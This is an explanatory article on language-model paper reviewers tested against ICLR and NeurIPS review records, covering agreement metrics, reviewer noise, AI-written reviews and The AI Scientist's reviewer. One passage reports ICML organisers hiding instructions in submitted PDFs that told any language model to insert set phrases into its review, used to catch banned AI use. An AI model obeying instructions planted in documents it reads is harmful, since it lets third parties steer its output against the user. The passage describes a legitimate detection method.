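# Language-model paper reviewers calibrated on conference review data

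## What is a language-model paper reviewer, and what is it compared with?

An automated reviewer is a large language model, together with its prompts and any added steps, that reads a research paper and produces a review much like a conference reviewer's, with scores, strengths and weaknesses, and often a recommendation to accept or reject. Authors use these systems to get comments on drafts. Builders of automated research systems, such as Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, use them to score the papers their systems write. To test the scores, researchers usually run the reviewer on papers that people have already reviewed and measure how closely its reviews agree with theirs. Most of those papers come from machine learning conferences, especially the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), so the comparison depends heavily on how those conferences score papers.

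### How a conference reviews a paper

Authors upload anonymised papers to OpenReview, the website that ICLR and other conferences use for reviewing. The organisers reject submissions that break the rules (a "desk rejection") and assign each of the rest to three to five reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers themselves. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that about two thirds of the papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025 had four reviews.

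ICLR's 2026 guide gives reviewers four questions to answer: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and how significant the work is. The reviewer then writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, and gives numerical scores for soundness (whether the methods and evidence hold up), presentation, contribution, overall rating and confidence. Explaining their 2027 policies, the ICLR chairs described correctness as mostly objective and significance as "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's taste.

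For the overall rating, reviewers in 2024 and 2025 could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 meant just below the acceptance bar and 6 just above. In 2026 the choices were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A weak reject and a weak accept were one point apart in 2025 and two points apart in 2026, so errors measured in points are not directly comparable between those years.

Once the reviews are out, the authors reply and may revise the paper, and reviewers may change their scores. Kargaran and colleagues found that in 2025 reviewers left 75% of scores unchanged, raised 23% and lowered 1%, which raised the average paper's score from 4.78 to 5.15. An area chair, a senior researcher in charge of the paper, then weighs the reviews and the discussion, writes a "meta-review" and recommends a decision. ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* call for three good reviews per paper and, for borderline papers, an online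 meeting with the reviewers.

Area chairs do more than average the scores. Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics*, a page that also covers earlier years, lists an accepted 2024 paper with an average score of 3.6 and a rejected one with 8.0. Most accepted papers are presented as posters and a few as talks ("orals"), and some years have a "spotlight" tier in between. The average scores in 2024 were 4.73 for rejected papers, 6.25 for posters, 7.10 for spotlights and 7.57 for orals.

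ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 submissions and 5,355 acceptances for its 2026 conference. It accepted 27.4% of all submissions and 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers.

### Why ICLR became the test set

ICLR makes nearly all of this public, including the papers, reviews, replies, scores and decisions, and it keeps rejected and withdrawn papers online with the accepted ones. The rejected papers make this record especially useful because many review collections contain only accepted papers, on which a program that always answers "accept" is never wrong. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first public dataset of peer reviews. The dataset has 9,152 reviews from the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), all for accepted papers. It has only 427 papers from ICLR 2017, but 255 of those were rejected.

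Other sources also have gaps in their coverage of rejected papers. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 3,096 accepted papers from *Nature* journals and added ICLR papers partly because ICLR covers both accepted and rejected work. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used papers from the reviewing system of the computational linguistics conferences, where authors and reviewers must first consent to release. Its rejected papers had barely more than one review each. Researchers who want rejected papers with several reviews each therefore turn to ICLR. *Deep Transfer Learning Based Peer Review Aggregation and Meta-review Generation* (2024) used 19,878 reviews to predict decisions, and all but 314 came from ICLR.

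The openness also has drawbacks. A model's training data may include the papers and even the decisions on them. Liang and colleagues guarded against this by using only papers more recent than GPT-4's training data, and for a current model only the latest review rounds are safe. ICLR scheduled its 2027 reviews for release on November 5, 2026, and its decisions for December 16. Some of the "human" reviews were also written with help from AI. In *AI-Driven Review Systems*, Tyser, Segev and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that this was true of at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews.

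OpenReview displays only the final scores, which reviewers settled after reading the authors' reply, while an automated reviewer typically gets only the paper. The 2026 round of ICLR is an exception. In November 2025, ICLR learned that a flaw in OpenReview had exposed the names of anonymous reviewers, some of whom then faced bribes and threats, and it reset every review and score to its state before the discussion. A 2026 test set therefore contains reviewers' initial scores rather than the revised scores found in a 2025 test set.

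### What goes in and what comes out

Hatzel and colleagues write the basic automated reviewer as r = f(M, ρ, s), where a model M, given instructions ρ and a submission s, produces a review r. The submission must first be converted to text. Liang and colleagues' program extracted the title, abstract, captions and main text from the PDF, put instructions in front, and had GPT-4 write its feedback in a single pass. Hatzel and colleagues also kept the tables, but they kept only the captions of figures, so the model had only a written description of any result shown in a graph.

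The instructions can be one line or a full set of conference rules. *OpenReviewer*, an anonymous ICLR 2024 submission, describes a GPT-4 reviewer whose prompt could include, besides the paper, the review form, the reviewer guide, the codes of ethics and conduct, the area chair guidelines and the previous year's score statistics. Some builders add steps, such as a dialogue between copies of the model in different roles.

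Suppose the paper proposes to train translation models faster by skipping some of their layers at random. The (invented) output might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Skips a random third of the layers at each training step; reports 25% less training time at equal translation quality. |
| Strengths | Simple method, clearly described. Code included. |
| Weaknesses | Two language pairs, both European. No comparison with earlier layer-skipping methods. One training run per setting. |
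| Questions | Does the saving hold for larger models? |
| Soundness | 2 out of 4 |
| Presentation | 3 out of 4 |
| Contribution | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall rating | 5 out of 10 |
| Confidence | 4 out of 5 |
| Decision | Reject |

A researcher can compare this form with the human record: the weaknesses with the reviewers' comments, the 5 with one reviewer's score or the average of four, and the "reject" with the conference's decision. An average of four scores varies less than a single score, so a model that agrees with the average better than one reviewer agrees with another isn't necessarily a better reviewer. Some systems don't give scores. For example, AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, is giving every 2027 submission an AI review of its factual correctness, with no score or recommendation.

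Attempts to predict reviews are older than GPT-4. In 2018 Kang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on PeerRead to predict whether a conference would accept a paper, but the classifiers could not follow the paper's argument. GPT-4 led researchers to try other reviewing tasks. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) planted one error in each of 13 short papers, and GPT-4 found 7 of them. It also chose the wrong abstract in six of ten pairs in which one was plainly better. Liu and Shah thought GPT-4 promising for specific checks but not yet for complete evaluations. Liang and colleagues had more encouraging results. On 1,709 ICLR papers, GPT-4's comments overlapped with an individual reviewer's slightly more (39%) than two reviewers' comments overlapped with each other (35%). In 2024 Tyser and colleagues had experts choose between pairs of anonymous reviews, and GPT-4 Turbo did slightly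 better than the human reviewers, with a fitted chance of about 51% of winning a direct comparison. Hatzel and colleagues were testing GPT-5.4 by the spring of 2026. Newer models have surpassed all the earlier ones, so a failure of GPT-4 in 2023 is weak evidence about what a current model can do.

### Measuring agreement

Take ten invented papers, of which the conference accepted four.

| Paper | Average human score | Conference decision | Automated score |
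|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | accept | 6 |
| B | 7.0 | accept | 8 |
| C | 6.5 | accept | 7 |
| D | 6.0 | accept | 8 |
| E | 5.5 | reject | 7 |
| F | 5.0 | reject | 6 |
| G | 5.0 | reject | 6 |
| H | 4.0 | reject | 6 |
| I | 4.0 | reject | 5 |
| J | 3.0 | reject | 5 |

To turn the automated scores into decisions one needs a threshold. The results for two possible thresholds are:

| Measure | Definition | Accept at 6 or more | Accept at 7 or more |
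|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all papers where the verdict matches the conference's | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | share of rejected papers marked accept | 67% | 17% |
| False negative rate | share of accepted papers marked reject | 0% | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers classified correctly | 67% | 79% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 | 0.75 |

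Precision is the share of papers the reviewer marked "accept" that the conference accepted, and recall is the share of papers the conference accepted that the reviewer marked "accept".

An accuracy of 60% shows no skill here, because a program that rejects everything also gets 60%. That program's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin, so balanced accuracy is the better measure when rejects outnumber accepts. On ICLR 2026, rejecting everything would score 61% if the test set held only papers that reached a decision, and 73% if it also included every other submission as a reject. Kang and colleagues' 65.3% on ICLR 2017 is a modest improvement on the 57.6% from always answering "reject". F1 has the opposite weakness to accuracy. It ignores correct rejections, and a program that accepts all ten papers still scores 0.57.

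AUC doesn't require a threshold. To calculate it, we pair each accepted paper with each rejected one, giving 24 pairs here. We count one point when the accepted paper has the higher automated score and half a point for a tie. The total is 21, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.88. Random guessing would give 0.5.

The remaining two measures compare the model's scores with the human reviewers' scores. Correlation (Pearson's r) is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0.64 here, lowered by the model's score of only 6 for paper A, the human reviewers' favourite. The correlation between the scores of two people who reviewed the same papers independently is called the inter-reviewer correlation, and it is the usual benchmark for how well a model could be expected to do. Mean absolute error is the average difference in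 points between the two sets of scores, regardless of which score is higher, and is 1.4 in this example.

Part of that gap is score inflation, because the automated scores average 6.4 and the human ones 5.4. Subtracting a point from every automated score would halve the error to 0.7 without changing the correlation or the AUC. A program that gave every paper a 5, without using any information about the papers, would have an error of 1.2, which is lower than the uncorrected reviewer's. This also happens with real papers. On a five-point scale, Hatzel and colleagues' best model missed the human average by 0.70, while a constant guess of 2.5 missed it by 0.64.

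### What "calibrated" can mean

Calibration here means adjusting an automated reviewer so that its scores or decisions fit those of past human reviewing. The easiest way is to move the threshold. Raising it from 6 to 7 in the invented table increased accuracy by 20 points but left the scores, and therefore the ranking, unchanged. A threshold chosen and tested on the same ten papers will also seem more accurate than it is.

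Changing the prompt changes the scores. Given only the paper and the review form, the GPT-4 reviewer in *OpenReviewer* gave an average rating of 7.21, while human reviewers averaged 5.88. Adding the reviewer guide raised its average to 7.58. Adding the area chair guidelines, which mention a target range for acceptances, lowered it to 4.61, and adding the previous year's statistics raised it to 5.56. That is close to the human average, but the prompt by then included a histogram of human scores. Even with similar averages, the system gave 4 or less to 22 papers that the human reviewers had rated 6 or more.

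It is also possible to leave the model's answers alone and fit weights to them, for example

predicted rating = b + w₁ × soundness + w₂ × presentation + w₃ × contribution,

with b and the weights chosen to come as close as possible to past human ratings. The inputs need not come from a language model. Kang and colleagues fitted their classifiers to countable features of the paper, and the most useful one for ICLR was whether it had an appendix: without that feature, accuracy fell by 5.4 points. An appendix does not make research good. Fitted weights pick up whatever went along with acceptance in the past, and Kang and colleagues could not tell whether their features marked strong papers or biased the reviewers.

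Training on reviews is the most extensive form of calibration because it changes the model's parameters, which affects its comments as well as its scores. *OpenReviewer* (2024), a different system from the GPT-4 reviewer of the same name, is a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 79,000 reviews from leading machine learning conferences. Its developers wanted a more critical reviewer after finding that general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended papers much more generously than human reviewers do.

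Conferences also use the word "calibration" for human judgments. Senior area chairs at ICLR are responsible for calibrating decisions across area chairs, and some venues have tried algorithms that correct for harsh and lenient reviewers. Liu and Shah report that those algorithms have not worked well, so the scores that automated reviewers have to match still reflect how harsh or lenient each human reviewer was.

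## How reliable are the human reviews used as the standard?

Having the same papers reviewed twice directly tests how much a decision depends on who the reviewers are. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference about as selective as ICLR, did this in 2014 and 2021. Each time, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees and compared their decisions.

### Two committees, the same papers

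Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the 2014 experiment, which they ran as chairs of the conference. They split the reviewers into two committees at random and assigned the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions for review by both committees, and 166 completed it. The committees both accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. The median forecast before the results came out was slightly higher, at around 30%. The community was surprised that each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. A rerun would therefore have changed about half of the conference programme. This estimate is rough because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence's analysis gives a range of about 38% to 64%.

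The 2021 experiment was about five times as large. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, gave each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, made a second copy of the paper in OpenReview, and split the people at random between the copies. The reviewers and area chairs did not know about the experiment. The authors did, and had to answer each set of reviews separately. For the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the result was:

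| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 99 | 107 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 96 | 462 |

Authors withdrew the remaining 118 papers after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, again about half. NeurIPS had grown more than fivefold since 2014 with no visible loss of consistency.

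The 23% disagreement rate counts withdrawn papers as agreement, although no committee decided on them. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and gets 26.6%. On the other hand, many of the disagreements were about papers near the acceptance threshold. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and if those cases count as agreement, the 23% falls to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the papers on which the committees disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% the respondent stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

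Some of the disagreement came from one committee finding a wrong proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed, rather than from noise in judging borderline papers. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 for a talk or spotlight and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

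The experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement because some authors put their effort into the copy with the better scores. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee reviewing that copy. Only two of those papers were accepted, so the effect on the totals is probably small.

The table also shows how one human committee would perform if another committee's decisions were the standard. Here committee 1 is the standard and committee 2 takes the place of the automated reviewer:

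| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (99 + 462) / 764 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (share of accepted papers marked accept) | 99 / 206 | 0.48 |
| Specificity (share of rejected papers marked reject) | 462 / 558 | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.48 + 0.83) / 2 | 0.65 |
| F1 | 2 × 99 / (206 + 195) | 0.49 |

Rejecting all 764 papers would also have given an accuracy of 0.73. The balanced accuracy of 0.65 is closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect agreement (1). Swapping the committees gives 0.66. Counting the 118 withdrawn papers as joint rejections raises the accuracy to 0.77 and the balanced accuracy to 0.67. Anyone who uses this experiment as a human baseline, as The AI Scientist did, therefore has to decide how to treat the withdrawn papers. The baseline also reflects the decisions of a whole committee, with about four reviewers, a discussion and an area chair, so a single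 reviewer would presumably do worse.

### How well two reviewers agree

Published correlations between reviewers' scores range from 0.14 to 0.55. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found 0.18 over all 112,180 pairs of reviews at ICLR 2026, and 0.14 in a sample of 60 papers. Hatzel and colleagues found 0.26 in their papers from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the computational linguistics conferences. The 0.55 comes from NeurIPS 2014 and measures something different, although Hatzel and colleagues quote it next to the lower figures.

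Cortes and Lawrence correlated the average score from one committee with the average from the other, and averages correlate more strongly than single scores. With three reviewers per committee, a correlation of 0.55 between averages corresponds to about 0.29 between individual reviewers (the formula is in the next section). Beygelzimer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.575 between first-round averages in 2021, which the same conversion reduces to about 0.25.

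| Reviews | Reported correlation | Between | Per single reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, before discussion | 0.18 | two reviewers | 0.18 |
| ICLR 2025, before discussion | 0.15 | two reviewers | 0.15 |
| ICLR 2025, after discussion | 0.33 | two reviewers | 0.33 |
| ACL Rolling Review, 2024–2025 | 0.26 | two reviewers | 0.26 |
| NeurIPS 2021, before discussion | 0.575 | averages of about four | about 0.25 |
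| NeurIPS 2014 | 0.55 | averages of about three | about 0.29 |

Cortes and Lawrence had also corrected their scores for harsh and lenient reviewers, but that explains little of the difference. Their model splits reviewer j's score for paper i into three parts,

y = f + b + ε,

where f is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b is the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and ε is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The fitted variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Harshness is less than a tenth of the total, and removing it raises the correlation that the model implies for two single reviewers only from 0.46 to 0.50. Most of the noise comes from people who disagree about the particular paper, and no correction of their scales will remove it.

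The two ICLR 2025 figures come from *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026). For papers that were not withdrawn, the correlation rose from 0.15 in the first round to 0.33 at the end, so the timing of the scores matters a great deal. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) independently reports a similar final-score figure of 0.327 for a single reviewer, based on 8,655 submissions to the same conference. The 0.18 for 2026 is comparable to the first-round figures because ICLR reset that year's scores to their state before the discussion.

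The correlation between two reviewers also depends on which papers they review. It equals B / (B + W), where B is the variance in quality between papers and W is the variance among reviewers of the same paper. It can fall because papers have become more alike, even if reviewers are as careful as before. Arbuzov and colleagues think something like this happened at ICLR. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance among reviewers of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, but the estimated variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. Fewer papers were clear accepts, and more were near the acceptance threshold. It is unclear from the ratings whether submissions had become more uniform or reviewers had become more reluctant to give an 8. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 among rejected papers and 0.21 among accepted ones, which might mean that reviewers agree more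 easily on bad papers, though only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) measured how often independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. If scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers' scores.

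### What the noise implies for a model's score

Suppose each reviewer's score is the sum of an opinion T that all reviewers share and an error of the reviewer's own, and scale the scores so that each has variance 1. The correlation r between two reviewers is then the variance of T, and the errors have variance 1 − r. Averaging k scores leaves T alone and divides the error variance by k, so the average has variance

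r + (1 − r)/k = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Now add one more reviewer, who was not among the k. The covariance of this reviewer's score with the average is r, because T is all that they have in common. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives their correlation:

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

A perfect predictor of T would do better, because it has no error of its own. Its correlation with the average is

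√(kr) / √(1 + (k − 1)r),

and the square of this is the correlation between the averages of two separate panels of k reviewers. (That squared expression is the formula behind the conversions in the table above.) With four reviewers per paper:

| Correlation between two reviewers | One more reviewer | Average of four more reviewers | Perfect predictor of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (ICLR 2026, first round) | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
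| 0.264 (ACL Rolling Review) | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 0.33 (ICLR 2025, final) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Given the ACL figure, a model whose scores correlate at 0.45 with the average of four human scores agrees with that average better than a typical fifth reviewer would, but much less well than a second panel of four would. Even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only 0.77. Most papers in Hatzel and colleagues' data had only one or two reviews, which would lower the maximum to 0.51 for one review or 0.65 for two.

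Test sets with an artificially wide spread of scores have the opposite effect. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms* used 232 ICLR 2025 papers, with about 30 from each score level between 2 and 8 and every available paper at the extremes. The ceiling was 0.815 for the whole conference and 0.951 for this sample. A model will therefore get a higher correlation on the sample without being any better at judging papers.

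The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that all reviewers are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. In Arbuzov and colleagues' estimates for 2023, the scores of two reviewers who both called themselves confident correlated at about 0.27, compared with about 0.20 for two who did not. Giving more weight to confident reviewers would make the average a somewhat better standard.

The more serious problem is that the reviews aren't independent, because reviewers read each other's reviews and then change their scores. Agreement at ICLR 2025 rose from 0.15 to 0.33, and some of the rise may have come from corrected misunderstandings and some from reviewers giving way to each other. To find out how much giving way could explain, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated first-round reviews and then changed each rating the way real reviewers had changed theirs, given the same initial rating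 and a similar distance from the other reviewers. The simulation added no new information about the papers, yet agreement rose to 0.26, and the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real rebuttals do contain information, but the scores alone can't show how much it helped.

The NeurIPS experiments also suggest that discussion doesn't mainly bring reviewers closer to the truth about a paper. If it did, it should also have brought two separate committees closer to each other. In 2021, the correlation between their average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before the discussion to 0.586 after it. For 2014, Cortes and Lawrence's model put the correlation between single corrected scores at 0.50. If the errors were independent, averages of three such scores should have correlated at about 0.75 across the committees, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes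 and Lawrence treat the 0.50 and the 0.55 as consistent, but the first is for single scores and the second is for averages.

Huang found a similar gap when he fitted a model to the public final scores and simulated two committees of four reviewers each. The simulated disagreement was 21.9%, compared with 26.6% in the NeurIPS experiment. He thinks the simulated figure is lower because the model treats convergence within a committee as a real property of the paper. Randomness in the area chairs' decisions could also account for most of the gap, since adding it raised the simulated disagreement to 25.7%. Either way, final scores make reviewers look more reliable than they are, and the 0.81 in the last row of the table is probably too high an upper limit for a model that has read only the paper.

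There is a further catch in the phrase "perfect predictor". T is whatever reviewers have in common, including their common mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers according to the number of references. They would agree perfectly and both be wrong. (Among the papers accepted in 2014, higher scores did not go with more citations later.)

### When the reviewer helped to set the standard

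The average in the calculation above did not include the fifth reviewer's score. But when researchers compare human reviewers with a conference's decision, those reviewers' own scores often contributed to the decision.

This advantage can be calculated for averages. If any two reviewers' scores correlate at r = 0.264, a reviewer correlates at 0.37 with the average of three colleagues, but at 0.67 with the average of all four scores, including their own. If four reviewers gave completely random scores, each would still correlate at 0.5 with the average of the four. An automated reviewer lacks this advantage because it took no part in the process. If it matches the human reviewers on this kind of test, it may be the better predictor.

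Decisions behave much like averages here because they follow the scores closely. Huang predicted ICLR decisions from the average and spread of a paper's final scores with an AUC of 0.933. Reviewers may also adjust their scores to match the decision they expect. Arbuzov and colleagues looked at papers with one review scored well below the rest. The conference accepted 53% of these papers when the reviewer later raised that score, against 19% when the score didn't change. The records don't show whether the higher score led to acceptance or the reviewer raised it after seeing where the discussion was heading.

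Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one of each. The average human score predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average score from AI-generated reviews. They interpret this as a practical drawback of AI reviewing. But the area chairs saw all of these reviews and may have discounted the ones that looked machine-written, in which case human scores would predict the decision better even if they were not better judgments. The human averages also tend to rest on more reviews, and among papers with at least two of each kind the gap shrinks to 0.798 against 0.751. The average of all reviews together was the best predictor, at 0.884, as one would expect if the decision drew on all of them.

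A reviewer's influence on the average score they are tested against can easily be removed by leaving their own score out. Nobody can remove one person's influence from a decision afterwards, so a fair human baseline for decisions needs a second committee, as in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. Outsiders can't run a new automated reviewer on that full experiment, because the reviews are public only for accepted papers and for rejected papers whose authors agreed. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), which uses the public part, has 298 of the 882 papers.

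### A standard that keeps changing

The ICLR 2027 reviews are a poorer standard than earlier ones. Arbuzov and colleagues counted 40,458 papers with public ratings in early November 2026, more than twice as many as the year before. Each paper had 3.09 reviews on average, down from about 3.9, and reviewers had four rating levels instead of six. In a simulation of the 2027 conference, fresh reviewers picked only 47% of the same papers again, compared with 52% for 2026. Most of this drop came from the shorter scale and the missing reviews, which left many papers tied at the threshold.

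A growing share of the reviews treated as human are written by AI. Baumann and colleagues used labels from Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified 15,899 of the 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. Because detectors make mistakes, they also looked for paper authors who had publicly accused a reviewer of using AI. They found 58 such cases, and Pangram had independently labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. In the other eight cases, the paper authors had offered only vague suspicions.

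About a fifth of the reviews were labelled fully AI-generated, but 57% of the papers in Baumann and colleagues' analysis of decisions (8,108 of 14,174) had at least one such review. An automated reviewer tested on these papers is therefore partly being compared with other language models. In a separate trial, Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the same 60 papers. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 for the human reviewers of those papers. If models also supplied the scores in the AI-generated reviews, a new model could agree better with the recorded scores without agreeing any better with people. However, the labels apply only to the text, and a reviewer may well have chosen the score and let a model write the rest.

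Banning language models has not kept them out of conference reviews. In 2026 ICML, another large machine learning conference, barred some reviewers from using them at all and let others use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe checking the ban by hiding instructions in the PDFs that told any language model to put two particular phrases into its review. This method catches only reviewers who upload the file and paste the answer mostly unread, but it still exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. The conference rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

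Actual use was much more common than that. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey taken after the conference, in which 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses or having the model draft part of the review. The survey excluded the people already caught, and others who broke the rules may have been less willing to answer. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which classified as human-written only 52% of those for papers under the ban and 37% of those for papers under the permissive policy.

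In the same study, the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random tenth to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned willing reviewers to a policy and compared their reviews on 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. The scores differed by 0.002 points.

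AI use could affect scores without the experiment detecting it, because the experiment tested the rules, and the rules changed behaviour only modestly. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If AI involvement shifted a reviewer's score by half a point, this 13-percentage-point difference in use would change the gap between the groups' average scores by about 0.06 points, which is within the experiment's margin of error of 0.07. The experiment also compared averages, and AI use could make reviews of the same paper more alike without changing the average score.

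Only reviews written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are certain to be human, but current models have probably seen those reviews and the acceptance decisions in training.

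## How did The AI Scientist's reviewer work, and did it match human reviewers?

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, generates ideas for machine learning experiments, runs the experiments and writes papers about them. It can produce hundreds of papers a week, too many for its developers to grade by hand, so they added an automated reviewer and tested it on human-written papers from ICLR.

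The reviewer has two versions. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the second, which runs on o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Most of the technical detail is in the supplement to another version of the 2026 paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which lists the authors in a different order.

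The *Nature* paper claims that the reviewer predicts acceptance decisions "on par with human reviewers". This is true of balanced accuracy, which was 0.66 for both on papers too recent for the model to have seen in training. But they made very different errors. The human committee missed about half of the accepted papers, while the automated reviewer let through about half of the rejected ones.

### From PDF to decision

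A program called PyMuPDF extracts the raw text from the PDF. The model then gets a prompt containing the paper, the NeurIPS review form and guidelines, and a sentence telling it that it is an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue. It must return the usual comments and scores in a fixed format, including an overall score from 1 to 10 and a verdict of accept or reject. The form is from NeurIPS, although the test papers are from ICLR.

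One model generates five reviews from the same prompt, which differ only because its word selection is partly random. The model then receives all five reviews with an instruction to act as area chair, and merges them into one review with a final decision. Its instructions as area chair are to make a critical and cautious decision that finds consensus and respects every reviewer's opinion.

Merging five reviews copies the structure of a conference, but five samples from one model provide less information than reviews from five people. Human reviewers' errors are at least partly independent, so averaging reduces them. If GPT-4o overrates a certain kind of paper, it will probably do so in all five reviews, and merging them removes only the random part of the error. In 2024, merging reduced the variance of the results but hardly improved them. That may be because the reviewer's listed sampling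 temperature was 0.1, at which a model's answers vary little.

The reviewer uses only the paper and what the model learned in training. It doesn't search the literature, so it can recognise an old idea only if the model's training covered it. It can't get clarification from the authors, and it has no access to the code or the experiment logs. Yamada and colleagues left out the logs because human reviewers usually judge only the final paper.

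| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
| Rounds in which the model revises its own review | up to 5 | none |
| Example reviews in the prompt | 1 | none |
| Told to reject when unsure | yes | no |
| Reviews merged per paper | 5 | 5 |
| Final decision | accept if the overall score is 6 or more | the verdict of the model acting as area chair |
| Test papers | 500 from ICLR 2022 | 1,000 from ICLR 2017–2024, and about as many from 2025 |

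In the 2024 version, the model revised each review up to five times, with instructions to keep to the spirit of the original review unless it had glaring problems. Self-revision and the example review each added about two percentage points of accuracy. Yamada and colleagues tried both again with o4-mini, but neither clearly helped, so they dropped both. Giving the model the figures made no clear difference either.

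### Calibrating the 2024 version

The 2024 prompt told the model that if a paper was bad or it was unsure, it should "give it bad scores and reject it". How the models applied this depended on the model. Lu and colleagues first used each model's own verdict and then replaced the verdict with a threshold on the overall score:

| Model and rule | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
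|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own verdict | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score of 8 or more | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o mini, own verdict | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini, score of 6 or more | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, own verdict | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, score of 6 or more | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

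Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, even though it was told to reject when unsure. Its decisions didn't resemble a conference's until Lu and colleagues raised its acceptance threshold to 8, a "strong accept" on the NeurIPS scale. Even then, it was a much weaker reviewer than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o had the opposite problem. It marked only about 11% of the papers "accept", but gave about 42% of them a score of 6 ("weak accept") or more, so the score and the verdict contradicted each other in at least three out of ten reviews. Calibration made Claude stricter and GPT-4o more lenient.

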